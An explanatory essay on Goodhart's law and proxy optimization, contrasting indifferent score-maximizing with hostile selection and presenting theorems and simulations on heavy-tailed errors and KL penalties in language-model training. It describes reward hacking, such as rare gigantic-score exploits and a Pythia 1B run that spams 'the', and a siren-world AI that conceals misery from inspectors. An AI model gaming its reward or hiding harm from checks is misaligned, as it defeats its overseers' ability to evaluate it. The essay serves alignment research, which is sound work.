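# Whether proxy-maximizing failures are aimed at the designer's interests or merely indifferent to them

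## How does choosing the highest score differ from choosing the most harmful error?

Proxy optimization means choosing among options by a measurable stand-in for what one actually wants. A school district that wants children to read well buys the program with the best test results. A company that wants a helpful AI system trains it to earn high ratings from users. The stand-in is usually decent but never perfect, and searching hard for the highest score tends to select options whose scores are misleading. This is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone puts pressure on them for purposes of control. Most people know it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

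Goodhart's law predicts that something will go wrong, but not how badly. A process that simply picks the highest score does so regardless of how much its errors harm the designer, so some will do a lot of harm and others hardly any. An adversary who knew the same flaws in the measure would search them for the most harmful error. It is easy to mistake such a process for an adversary because the same flaws cause the harm in both cases.

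The goal, V, is a number representing what the designer actually wants. The score, or proxy, U, is the measurable stand-in for V. The error, X = U − V, is positive when the score overstates an option's value. The baseline is the expected value of V for an option chosen without using the score, such as by a random draw.

A large error is not necessarily harmful. An option with a score of U = 100 and a true value of V = 80 has an error of 20 and is still excellent, while an option with U = 5 and V = −10 has a smaller error and is a disaster. Since U = V + X, where X is the error, ranking options by U favors high true value as well as large positive error. Which of the two contributes more to the top scores depends on how much each varies from option to option.

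### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

The simplest case is an auction for an item worth exactly $10 to everyone in the room, though nobody knows this. Five bidders guess its value at $8, $9, $10, $11 and $12, and each bids their guess. The average guess is correct, but the person who guessed $12 wins and pays $12 for a $10 item. Here V is $10 whoever wins and U is the guess, so the auction selects the guess with the largest X, +$2, even though nobody in the room meant to harm the winner.

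Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. They noticed that the tracts their company won in bidding for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico usually held less oil than it had expected. Thaler and Imas (2025), in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, report the engineers' explanation that the tracts a company wins are the ones its own geologists were most optimistic about, rather than a random sample of the tracts it bids on. A formal model in *On Competitive Bidding* later supported this hypothesis and showed that it holds much more generally.

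The effect can persist even when bidders' estimates are too low on average. Thaler reports an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson held 48 auctions of jars worth $8 among M.B.A. students in Boston. The students' average guess was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. The evidence from oil leases is mixed. Walter Mead and two colleagues studied 1,223 Gulf leases and found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, using different assumptions about prices and discount rates, found that the firms made money, although 12 of 18 would have made more by bidding lower. Thaler allows for both results by distinguishing a harsh version of the curse, in which the winner loses money, from a mild version, in which she makes a smaller profit than she expected.

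That split matters more outside auctions, where the chooser doesn't have to pay her own estimate. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that when someone estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate, that option should turn out worse than its estimate on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that draws on Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, gives figures for this shortfall. If three options are all truly worth 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 0.85. With thirty options, it will average about 2. The larger set increases selection pressure, meaning how hard the search pushes on the score, and more than doubles the average gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value.

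But the chooser in this example has lost nothing, because every option was worth 0 and the baseline was also 0. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) makes the same point about decisions in general. The curse is that the chooser overestimates what the choice will bring, though the choice itself may be perfectly good. The overestimate harms someone who relies on it to set a budget, but not someone who only wanted the best available option.

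Indifferent errors can lead to harmful choices, not just disappointing ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI alignment, gives an example. Five actions are each worth $10, and their estimated values are off by about $2. Five others are each worth −$20, and their estimates are off by about $100. All ten estimates are unbiased. The best-looking good action will score around $12, and the best-looking bad one around $96. If the errors follow a bell curve, the search picks a bad action about nine times in ten. The average result is roughly −$17, compared with −$5 for choosing at random and −$20 for the worst possible choice. The search only takes the highest score, but it does nearly as badly as an enemy would, because the estimates are least accurate for the worst actions.

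Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior expectation, using Bayes' rule. If true values and errors both roughly follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

prior mean + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − prior mean),

where τ is the spread of the true values and σ the typical miss. In Yudkowsky's example the prior mean is −$5 and τ is $15. The bad action with a score of $96 shrinks to about −$3, the good one with a score of $12 stays near $12, and the search now picks correctly. When all the estimates are equally noisy, and start from the same prior, the correction lowers every high estimate without changing the ranking, so it cures the disappointment and leaves the choice alone. It also needs someone to know how noisy each estimate is. Yudkowsky's worry is that a wide enough search will find the places where that knowledge is wrong.

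### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result Goodhart's curse. People try to give a powerful AI their values, V, but manage to give it only an approximation, U. The AI then maximizes U over an enormous space of possible actions. Even if U is right on average around any given action, the action that maximizes U will tend to be one where U is higher than V. A more capable AI can search a larger space and so find smaller loopholes.

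He compares the AI to a genie that finds the loophole in every wish. The genie seeks very high values of U, and at those values U is unusually likely to diverge from V. It need not be evil, or know what the wisher meant and try to thwart it. The wisher may find it hard to tell this genie from a malicious one because both keep finding loopholes, although they differ in which ones they find.

Yudkowsky also concedes that nobody had convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse, and he gives a case in which it has little effect. If U and V follow a joint bell curve with a positive correlation, then picking the highest U is the best available strategy and will probably deliver a very high V. In his contrasting example, an AI that learned to maximize smiles as a proxy for happiness might fill the world with molecule-sized smiley faces, which score extremely well but contain no happiness.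 Maximizing real happiness would also have produced more smiles than usual, but far fewer than the smiley faces. So the outcome that maximizes V scores fairly high on U, even though the outcome that maximizes U is worthless in terms of V. He took this asymmetry as a hint about the missing conditions.

### Four ways a score comes apart from the goal

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, sorted these failures into four kinds, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave each a simple model. Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their basic setup, a regulator (here, the designer) sets a threshold c and permits only the options with U ≥ c. Garrabrant's running example uses height as a proxy for basketball ability.

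The regressional effect is the optimizer's curse again. The score U is the true value V plus noise, so an option with a large U probably has both a large V and large noise. Very tall people are good at basketball on average, but a random seven-footer would probably not match the best player in the league, who at the time was 6'3". Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, since any inexact score produces it. Garrabrant calls it by far the most benign of the four effects, since the option with the highest score is still the best bet.

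The extremal effect appears when a search reaches options for which the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk. In one model, the error is a constant k₁ up to U = a and a different constant k₂ beyond it. If k₂ is much bigger than k₁, an option just past a is worth far less than one just short of it, and a designer who had looked only at ordinary options could not have known this. The effect can also appear when the designer fits too simple a formula to ordinary cases, leaving out terms that are too small to notice there but dominate at the extreme.

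Garrabrant's geometric example of the extremal effect also separates indifference from hostility. Suppose a proxy U and the true goal V follow a bell curve with positive correlation, both centered on 0, and only points inside a circle of radius 10 are possible. If we sample a few points and choose the one with the highest U, its V tends to be high too. Taking more samples improves V further for a while, but as the number of samples grows without limit, the chosen point approaches the rightmost point of the circle, where U = 10 and V = 0. Selecting harder for U therefore eventually erases all the gains in V, but it only returns V to its baseline. An enemy who had to choose a point with U of at least 6 could pick one where U = 6 and V = −8.

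The causal effect occurs when someone raises the score in a way that bypasses the goal, as when a coach puts his players in high heels to make the team taller.

The fourth kind, adversarial, involves another agent with its own goals, as when aspiring professionals lie about their height. This category has attracted the most criticism. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argued that it is extremely broad compared with the others, and that many of its cases are really problems of delegation, in which a principal gives an agent the wrong incentives. (It also questioned whether the regressional effect belongs under Goodhart's law, because a mediocre measure that stays equally mediocre at the top of its range hasn't collapsed.) Manheim replied that the adversarial category had been the least clear of the four and needed further work. Its breadth makes it hard to use for deciding whether a failure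 is aimed at the designer's interests, because it covers both agents who are indifferent to those interests, as a salesman might be, and saboteurs who mean to harm them.

### Three selection rules

Three rules separate the cases that the word "adversarial" runs together. All of them operate on the same options and the same flawed score.

- An indifferent optimizer maximizes U.
- A self-interested agent has some interest W of its own and maximizes W subject to U ≥ c. It needs the designer's approval, which the score governs, and beyond that it neither seeks nor avoids harm to the designer.
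- A hostile adversary minimizes V subject to U ≥ c.

In an invented example, a school district wants children to read well (V) and judges reading programs by a test (U). It accepts any program that scores at least 7, so c = 7. Whoever sells the program earns a profit (W).

| Program | Score U | Goal V | Error X | Seller's profit W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-group tutoring | 8 | 7 | +1 | 1 |
| Extra reading lessons | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
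| Present lessons, unchanged | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Test-taking drills | 10 | 4 | +6 | 3 |
| Tablet course | 9 | 1 | +8 | 9 |
| Cramming under threat of punishment | 8 | −5 | +13 | 2 |

The average V of the six programs is 3, which is the baseline. The district's best choice would be tutoring, with a V of 7.

The indifferent optimizer chooses the drills because they have the highest score, 10. They give the children a V of 4, much less than tutoring would have given them and slightly more than a random draw. The self-interested seller chooses the tablet course, which passes the bar and makes the most money but gives a V of only 1. The hostile adversary chooses the cramming, which passes with an 8 and teaches children to hate books.

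The numbers are made up, and the result partly depends on them. If the cramming scored 11, the indifferent optimizer would choose it too, with V at −5, and the first rule allows this. Whatever the numbers, neither of the other two rules can produce a lower V than the hostile adversary does, provided that at least one option passes, because the adversary takes the lowest V among the options that pass. Either the indifferent optimizer or the self-interested seller can do worse than the other. For example, a seller who earned most from tutoring would have served the children better than the search for the top score did.

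The threshold c also matters. If it rises from 7 to 9, the cramming no longer qualifies, and the most harm the adversary can do is to choose the tablet course. At 10, only the drills qualify, so all three rules choose them. When the designer insists on the maximum score, the adversary has no choice to make unless several options tie for it. Garrabrant made a related suggestion for keeping hostile influences out of a search: choose a very simple proxy and optimize it so hard that any plan containing anything extra loses. He immediately added that this was not a good plan, just all he had, because the extremal effect would still occur at the highest scores.

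The second rule contains the other two as special cases. If the agent cares only about the score, so that W = U, it behaves as an indifferent optimizer. If it gains exactly what the designer loses, so that W = −V, it is a hostile adversary, as in two-player poker, where one player wins what the other loses. Most real agents fall somewhere in between, and their effect on the designer depends on how their own interest, W, relates to V among the options that pass.

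### What "adversarial" usually means

In the literature on Goodhart's law, "adversarial" mostly refers to the second rule. The formulas show this, because the designer's goal does not appear on the agent's side.

Manheim and Garrabrant link one of their adversarial models to Campbell's law, which comes from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) and holds that the more weight people put on a social indicator in making decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. In the model, the designer's score is U = V + X, as usual. The agent knows this, moves first, and selects for high values of W × X. Suppose W and X can each be only +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The product is high when both are +1 or both are −1, so the agent keeps those options and discards the rest. The designer then selects for high U, which favors X = +1. Every remaining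 option with X = +1 also has W = +1, so the designer's selection also produces the high W the agent wanted. If the agent had not moved first, W would have been equally likely to be +1 or −1 among the options with X = +1.

The agent's formula, W × X, does not include V, the designer's goal. The agent benefits from the designer's error but is indifferent to the goal itself. A hostile agent's formula would need to include −V.

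The cobra effect, the other well-known adversarial model, has the same feature. The designer rewards the score, so the agent's interest becomes W + U, whatever it wanted before plus the reward. The agent then finds some neglected cause that raises U without affecting V. In the story behind the name, British authorities in India offered a bounty on dead cobras, and people began breeding them. The story is probably false. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* cites an 1873 newspaper that repeated the allegation but doubted it, and a panel of naturalists who called such breeding "highly improbable" in 1887. It also reports that archival research found no record of any prosecution. The economist Horst Siebert coined the term only in 2001.

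The Hanoi rat bounty is better documented. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) found no support for the cobra tale either, but credits the historian Michael Vann with discovering the true story of the Hanoi rats in French colonial archives. In 1902 the French administration in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid one cent for each rat's tail. Officials soon noticed living rats without tails, because the catchers were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed more. The score was the number of tails, the goal was fewer rats, and the catchers wanted the money. They had no wish for an epidemic in the city where they lived. Someone who did want one would have behaved differently, for instance by bringing in infected rats, and would have cared about tails only as cover.

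Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a similar corporate example, the energy company Enron. Some electricity grids set prices with an optimization program whose criteria everyone knows, so an owner of power plants can time maintenance to push prices in its own favor. Enron did this legally because it wanted revenue, and that revenue came from higher bills. Manheim's definition of a failure among several agents explicitly neither requires nor excludes malicious behavior.

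Garrabrant's original sketch of the adversarial effect comes closer to real opposition. It describes the agent's goal W and the designer's goal V as naturally opposed because both depend on common resources. Even there, the agent opposes the designer only because it wants the same resources for another purpose, and how widely that argument applies is a separate question. Under any of these models, "adversarial Goodhart" implies an agent that will exploit the score for gain, but not necessarily one that would accept a loss to do damage.

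### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong invented two thought experiments that correspond almost exactly to the third rule and the first. In one, a superintelligent AI is evil but so tightly controlled that it can only design possible future worlds and show them to human inspectors. If the inspectors approve a world, it comes about. They judge each world by their values, and use every summary, spot check and trick they can think of to find out what it is really like. But a whole future is far more complicated than any set of checks, so the AI designs a world that passes and puts as much misery as it can into whatever the checks miss.

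Armstrong calls this a siren world. He describes it as seeming complicated and a little frightening at first, but worth a second look. The longer the inspector studies it, the more she seems to learn about her own values, and each doubt she raises ends up reassuring her. This is what a very capable agent produces when it follows the third rule, minimizing V subject to U ≥ c.

A marketing world is the result of a search through all possible worlds for the one that does best on the inspectors' criteria. No evil AI designed it, and nobody has hidden anything in it. Its features are there because they impress inspectors, and it may be terrible in every other respect. Armstrong imagines two superintelligences awaiting an inspection that will measure happiness on a scale they both know. One looks after people who are independently happy and whom it does not force to do anything. The other runs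 human-like puppets that it can make appear to feel whatever it likes. The puppets will get the higher mark, because truly happy people don't constantly display their happiness for a possible observer.

Which kind would a search turn up? Armstrong sees the force of the thought that good worlds far outnumber siren worlds, since a siren world has to contain both the misery and the machinery that conceals it, and a good world needs neither. He takes little comfort from this, because the top scorer is by definition untypical. At the head of any ranking he expects marketing worlds, and only "possibly" siren worlds. (Most worlds that would merely pass, he thinks, are neither, which is why he favors gentler kinds of search.)

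His hedge about siren worlds fits the three rules. If such a world is possible, a blind search could find it even if no one designed it. But it would have to outscore every marketing world while using part of its resources for suffering and concealment, and hidden suffering adds nothing to its score. The evil AI only had to reach the required score. A siren world would win a blind search only if whatever makes it dreadful also raises its score, or if it deceives the inspectors better than any other world does.

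A commenter also questioned Armstrong's argument about marketing worlds. Even if U and V peak in different worlds, V need not be below average where U peaks. If the two are uncorrelated among the worlds that would pass, the top scorer is on average as good as a passing world drawn at random. Since the inspectors wrote their criteria to track what they value, it ought to be somewhat better. To expect a worse result, one has to assume that scoring very high on the criteria uses up something that real value needs. Armstrong offers the puppets as a reason to believe this. The commenter wanted the assumption stated explicitly and defended.

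## How much damage follows when the score's errors are unrelated to the goal?

The simplest assumption is that the errors are unrelated to the goal. In U = V + X, this means the error X is independent of the true value V, so knowing how good an option is doesn't help predict how far off its score will be. For example, an overseer might rate a research plan higher both for features that improve it and for features that don't, such as an impressive vocabulary or an optimistic tone. The errors are independent of the goal if the features that don't improve plans are equally common in good and bad ones and inflate their ratings by the same amount.

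Real errors are often related to the goal, and the results can be much worse when bad options tend to have the large errors. But the independent case is a good place to start, because neither the search nor the errors favor harm, and a few lines of algebra then show a limit to the damage.

### Why selection can't push the average below the baseline

Suppose the search accepts an option whenever its score U is at least t. An option with true value v passes if its error X is at least t − v, which has probability p(v) = P(X ≥ t − v). A higher v lowers the error needed to pass, and the distribution of X doesn't depend on v, so p(v) never falls as v rises.

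The average value of the accepted options is E[V·p(V)] / E[p(V)]. This is at least E[V] as long as V and p(V) don't have a negative covariance. To check that, draw two options independently, with values V₁ and V₂, and look at the product

(V₁ − V₂) × (p(V₁) − p(V₂)).

The two brackets never have opposite signs, so the product is never negative. Its expected value is exactly twice the covariance of V and p(V), so the covariance isn't negative either, and

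E[V | U ≥ t] ≥ E[V].

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical follow-up to a 2023 forum post on this subject, derives the same inequality by first fixing the error X at a value x. Passing then means V ≥ t − x, and removing the lowest values of V can't lower its average. This holds for every x, so it holds overall.

The argument also covers a search that picks the highest score out of n options, because an option's chance of beating all its rivals rises with its V. It only concerns averages, so any one choice can still turn out badly. It does not apply to an adversary, who looks at V directly and prefers options where it is low.

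### Why the tails of the error matter so much

Above this floor, hard selection might bring enormous gains or none. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the outcome depends mainly on the tail of X, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its extreme values are much more common than under any exponential distribution. (Formally, e^(sx) × P(X > x) goes to infinity for every s > 0.) Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution, or bell curve, is light-tailed.

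Their two theorems about selecting options with U ≥ t both assume that X and V are independent and that V has a finite mean.

- If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to 0 as t grows, and V has no upper limit, then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit.
- If X is subexponential, a slightly stricter condition than heavy-tailed, and t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to 0 for some p > 1, then E[V | U ≥ t] returns to E[V].

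So with light-tailed errors, selecting harder keeps paying off, and with errors sufficiently heavier-tailed than the goal, it ends up achieving nothing.

The reason is easiest to see by comparing an option with V = 1 to one with V = 0. The better option needs one unit less error to pass. How much more likely is it to pass?

| Threshold t | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error, P(X > x) = 1/x³ |
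|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 times | 2.7 times | 8 times |
| 5 | 110 times | 2.7 times | 2 times |
| 10 | 15,000 times | 2.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 100 | about 10⁴³ times | 2.7 times | 1.03 times |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that one unit of real value makes an option far more likely to pass the threshold, and this advantage grows as the threshold rises. With power-law errors, an error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99, so at high thresholds real value has almost no effect on which options pass. The options that pass are then a nearly random sample of all options, apart from their very large errors.

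Exponentially distributed errors are the boundary case. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out this case for a goal V spread evenly between 0 and 1. Selecting for higher scores raises the average V from its baseline of 0.5 at first, but V then levels off even if the score keeps rising. By the paper's formula, it levels off at about 0.9 if the average error is 0.1, and at about 0.58 if the average error is 1.

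Statisticians described the same effect decades earlier in another context. If a measurement is far from what prior knowledge suggests, and the instrument occasionally makes very large errors, it is sensible to ignore the reading. *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013) credits Bruno de Finetti with describing this "outlier rejection" in 1961, and A. P. Dawid with giving conditions in 1973 under which the updated expectation returns to the prior one. A score is a measurement of V, so when its errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score is evidence of a very large error.

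The second theorem requires p > 1 because even if X is usually responsible for a very high score, V occasionally will be, and V is then about as large as t. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a V of 1,000 adds 1 to V's average. For that average to fall all the way back to the baseline, V's extremes must be rarer than X's by more than a factor of t. If V has the much heavier tail, the theorem applies with X and V swapped, and the error returns to its average.

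The proof splits the possible values of V into four ranges. Very negative values are rare and would need an even larger error to pass. For ordinary values, the chance of passing varies so little with V that their distribution barely changes. Cases where V and X are both moderately large contribute little, because a large sum of heavy-tailed quantities nearly always comes from one extreme value rather than two moderate ones. The condition on p makes values of V near or above t too rare to matter.

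These theorems describe a limit that no real search reaches. Kwa and colleagues point out that a language model with a maximum output length has only finitely many possible outputs, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. In practice, the outcome depends on whether the errors look heavy-tailed over the range the search can reach.

### A million options

Suppose each of a million options has a V and an X drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The baseline is 0.

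The expected top score depends on the expected maximum of n normal draws, which has no exact formula. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen ways to estimate it. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation (0.2069 × ln ln n + 0.942)⁴. For a million draws, ln ln n is about 2.626, so the expected maximum is about 1.485⁴, or 4.87 standard deviations. Since U is the sum of two independent standard normals, its standard deviation is √2, and the expected top score is about 1.414 × 4.87 = 6.9.

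V and X have the same distribution, so on average each supplies half of the winner's score. The indifferent optimizer therefore gets a V of about +3.4. The best option in the set has a V of about +4.9, so the search captures about 70 percent of what was possible, using a score that is half noise. The chance that the winner falls below the baseline is roughly one in a million.

Now suppose a hostile adversary can choose any option with U ≥ 2. About 79,000 options qualify, with an average V of 1.3, but the adversary picks the one with the lowest V. An option with V = −1.8 qualifies only if its error is at least 3.8, and only about 7 in 100,000 options have an error that large. About 36,000 of the million options have V of −1.8 or lower, and adding up their chances of qualifying gives an expected 0.93 options this bad for the adversary to choose from. The median V of the adversary's pick is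 about −1.85.

The next case gives X a heavy tail and keeps everything else the same. For example, X can follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. This distribution looks much like a bell curve in the middle, but for large x the chance of an error above x is about 0.21/x³. Among a million options, the largest error is above 67 about half of the time, and the option that has it nearly always wins. At a score of 67, an option with V = 1 is only about 6 percent more likely than one with V = 0 to have the error needed to reach that score. The winner's V therefore averages about +0.06, and the winner is worse than the baseline almost half of the time.

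| Who chooses | V with normal errors | V with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent optimizer, top score | +3.4 | +0.06 |
| Hostile adversary, U ≥ 2 | −1.85 | −3.3 |
| Hostile adversary, U ≥ 5 | +0.7 | −2.9 |

For comparison, the worst option in the whole set has a V of about −4.9.

Heavy-tailed errors make things worse whether the optimizer is indifferent or adversarial. An indifferent optimizer loses nearly everything it would have gained, and an adversary gets a wider range of options to choose from. With normal errors, a strict threshold is a good defense even against an adversary, because only about 200 options score above 5 and the worst of them is still better than the baseline. An option with V = −3 would need an error above 8 to score above 5, which happens about once in 10¹⁵ draws with normal errors but about once in 2,500 with heavy-tailed ones. Raising the threshold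 from 2 to 5 therefore hardly hinders an adversary with heavy-tailed errors.

### The rise before the fall

The second theorem only describes where V ends up as the threshold rises. In the heavy-tailed example, the average V of the options that pass first rises a great deal, reaching 1.37 at a threshold of 2 and peaking at about 1.40 near a threshold of 2.5, which about 3 percent of the options meet. It then falls to 0.99 at a threshold of 4, 0.31 at 10 and 0.03 at 100.

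Kwa and colleagues found the same shape in simulations. They drew V and X from various distributions and took the option with the highest U out of N, with N running from 1 to 65,536 and 100 trials each. The standard deviation was 2 for V and usually 1 for X, so that most of the variation in the score came from real value. With normal errors, V kept rising. With lognormal or Student's t errors, V rose and then began to fall once N reached between 100 and 1,000 in five of six cases. In the sixth, where the error's tail was only moderately heavier than the goal's, V peaked much later, near the largest N they tried. They also tested errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, and V never rose noticeably above zero.

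So a designer with a limited search may care less about what happens as the search grows without bound than about where the peak is. *Whether or Where?* (2026) treats these as separate problems. It proposes measuring how V varies with an option's rank on the score, using a held-out set of options whose true value is known, and then deciding how large a search to allow. Using ranks makes sense because the shape of the score's tail alone can mislead. Replacing the score with its logarithm would thin the tail without changing which option comes first.

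Capping the score changes which option is chosen, because it creates ties. Suppose the designer in the heavy-tailed example caps the score at 2.5 and picks at random among the options that reach the cap. The average V is then 1.40, compared with 0.06 for the top scorer. The designer needs luck or knowledge to put the cap near the peak. The cap also protects only against errors unrelated to the goal. An adversary could still choose the worst of the roughly 31,000 options that reach the cap, which has a V of about −3.2.

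### Keeping an AI system close to its old behavior

Developers usually train a language model to produce higher-scoring answers rather than picking the best of a million. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from a second model, called a reward model, which is trained on people's ratings. Because developers know the score has errors, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the base policy, the ordinary behavior under which the score was observed to track the goal. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new distribution of answers differs from the base policy's.

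A KL penalty works well when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the original model's probability of each answer by e^(U/β), up to a constant, where U is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. Since U is the true value V plus an error X, the multiplier is e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). If X is independent of V, the second factor does not change the distribution of V, so V improves exactly as if training had used V as the score. Kwa and colleagues proved that V grows without limit as the penalty shrinks, provided V has no upper limit.

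With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty can fail completely. Kwa and colleagues proved that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves normally almost always and very rarely gives an answer with a gigantic score. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³. A policy that produces a score above 10,000 once in a thousand answers raises its average score by about 10 or more, at a KL divergence of about 0.02. Producing a score above a million once in 100,000 answers gives the same gain at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50. The rare answers with gigantic scores do nothing for V, and the others are as good as before, so V stays the same.

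They tried this on Pythia 1B, a small language model, by treating the output of a reward model as V and adding an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". Midway through training, the answers were reasonable but had more "the"s than usual. Later the answers filled up with the word, while the score passed a billion. The authors note that limiting the size of rewards would have prevented this, and that the result depends on such settings. (The actual reward models whose tails they measured looked light-tailed.)

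The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. With an ordinary penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence both keep growing, which might still allow V to rise. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level. Suppose a system can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the score, and how extreme each exploit is. To raise its score without exceeding the fixed divergence, it can make the exploits more extreme and offset the added divergence by exploiting less often or lowering the quality of its ordinary answers. Once the score is very high, exploiting less often would reduce it much more than lowering the quality would.

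Best-of-n selection is less vulnerable to this failure. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that if the tail of the score is no heavier than e^(−x^θ) for some θ > 0, the score after picking the best of n can grow only about as fast as (log n)^(1/θ). This condition allows tails heavier than exponential but excludes power laws. The paper concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the failure, but the bound limits only the score. For θ below 1, the second theorem still applies to a goal with a sufficiently lighter tail, so a large enough search would still bring V back to the baseline.

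### Benign, weak and strong Goodhart effects

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give names to these outcomes.

| Effect | What happens to V under ever harder selection | Correlation of U and V among the top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rises to its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Falls to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Not part of the definition |
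| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

The example with normal errors is benign. Over all options, U and V have a correlation of 0.71. Among options that score above 6, the correlation is only about 0.2, because their scores are close together and differ mostly by noise. Someone who looked only at these options might conclude that the score was nearly worthless, even though the score was used to select all of them. The heavy-tailed example counts as weak because V returns to 0 when it could have been much higher.

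A year earlier, El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used some of the same terms differently. They call the effect weak when further selection is useless, with a correlation near zero among the top scorers, and strong when further selection is harmful, with a negative correlation. They proved that independent power-law errors can produce the strong effect. Their main example again has a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection increases, V climbs close to 1, drops sharply, then settles at the value it would have with no selection.

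Even when errors are independent of value, score and value can be negatively correlated among the options that pass the threshold. A worse option needs a larger error to pass, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error exceeds it on average. If the density of the error falls as x^(−β), an option with value v that passes the threshold t has an expected score of t + (t − v)/(β − 2). With t = 10 and β = 3.5, that is 16.7 for an option worth 0 and 16 for an option worth 1.

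"Harmful" here is relative to the peak, while Majka and El-Mhamdi's "strong" is relative to the lowest value V can take. A curve that rises to a peak and sinks back to the baseline is strong under the 2024 definition and weak under the 2025 one. In the million-option example, V falls from 1.40 to about 0, but its minimum is −4.9. The 2025 definition is more useful for comparing indifference with hostility, since a hostile adversary aims for the minimum. By the inequality at the start, independent errors cannot produce a strong effect under that definition unless V never varies. Majka and El-Mhamdi's own example of a strong effect uses errors that depend on the goal.

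Later work can blur this difference. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses the strong effect to mean that optimization past the peak is harmful, and argues that this is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Human preferences are complicated, so the error can grow in the many directions that the score leaves out, and nobody can measure its tail in advance because nobody can write down the true goal. That is a fair reason to expect a peak and to worry about missing it. But the paper also describes behavior that becomes progressively opposed to what the developer intended, and heavy tails alone don't produce that. They bring V back to the baseline, and V falls below it only if the errors are related to the goal.

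Finding the peak is hard, and the available rules of thumb vary widely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with power-law errors and a score that correlates 0.9 with the goal, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 percent may already be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures fit a goal with a fixed maximum, where there is soon nothing left to gain. In the heavy-tailed example above, the goal has no maximum, and V kept improving up to about the top 3 percent with a correlation of only 0.71. In another of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, where the goal also follows a power law, the peak came only around the top one in four million.

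They also report a puzzling numerical result for lognormal errors and a goal between 0 and 1, in which V rises, falls and then rises again to a new high. They warn that the computation may be unreliable. Since the lognormal is subexponential, the theorem of Kwa and colleagues implies that V eventually returns to the baseline, so the second rise, if it is real, can't last.

### Is it a catastrophe to end up where one started?

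Kwa and colleagues call a return to the baseline "catastrophic Goodhart". Under the 2023 forum post in which Kwa and Thomas first presented the idea, a reader objected to the word. He would keep it for outcomes much worse than average, such as an AI using everyone's atoms for something else. Ending up no better than without any optimization "isn't very bad; it's where we started from!" He worried that people at an AI company could even read the theorem as good news, a proof that the worst case does no harm, and go full speed ahead. (He granted that the effort put into the search would be wasted.)

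The authors replied that they had borrowed "catastrophic" from "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing its skill at one task when it learns another, and had not meant a global catastrophe. They had wanted to study independent errors, which cannot make the outcome worse than the baseline. Other researchers had already shown how optimizing for one thing can damage another. The authors agreed that this kind of failure is probably more important overall, but they found it more interesting that optimization can fail even when the errors are unrelated to the goal.

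They also questioned the reader's idea of an average outcome. He seemed to picture a random policy as an agent too incompetent to do much damage. For today's systems, they said, the baseline is a model no better aligned than before its alignment training, which is already a bad result for the company that made it. A superintelligent system might be able to bring about almost anything, so a random choice among its options might put the world irreversibly into a random state, which would be a global catastrophe.

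I'd put the disagreement down to two meanings of "where we started".

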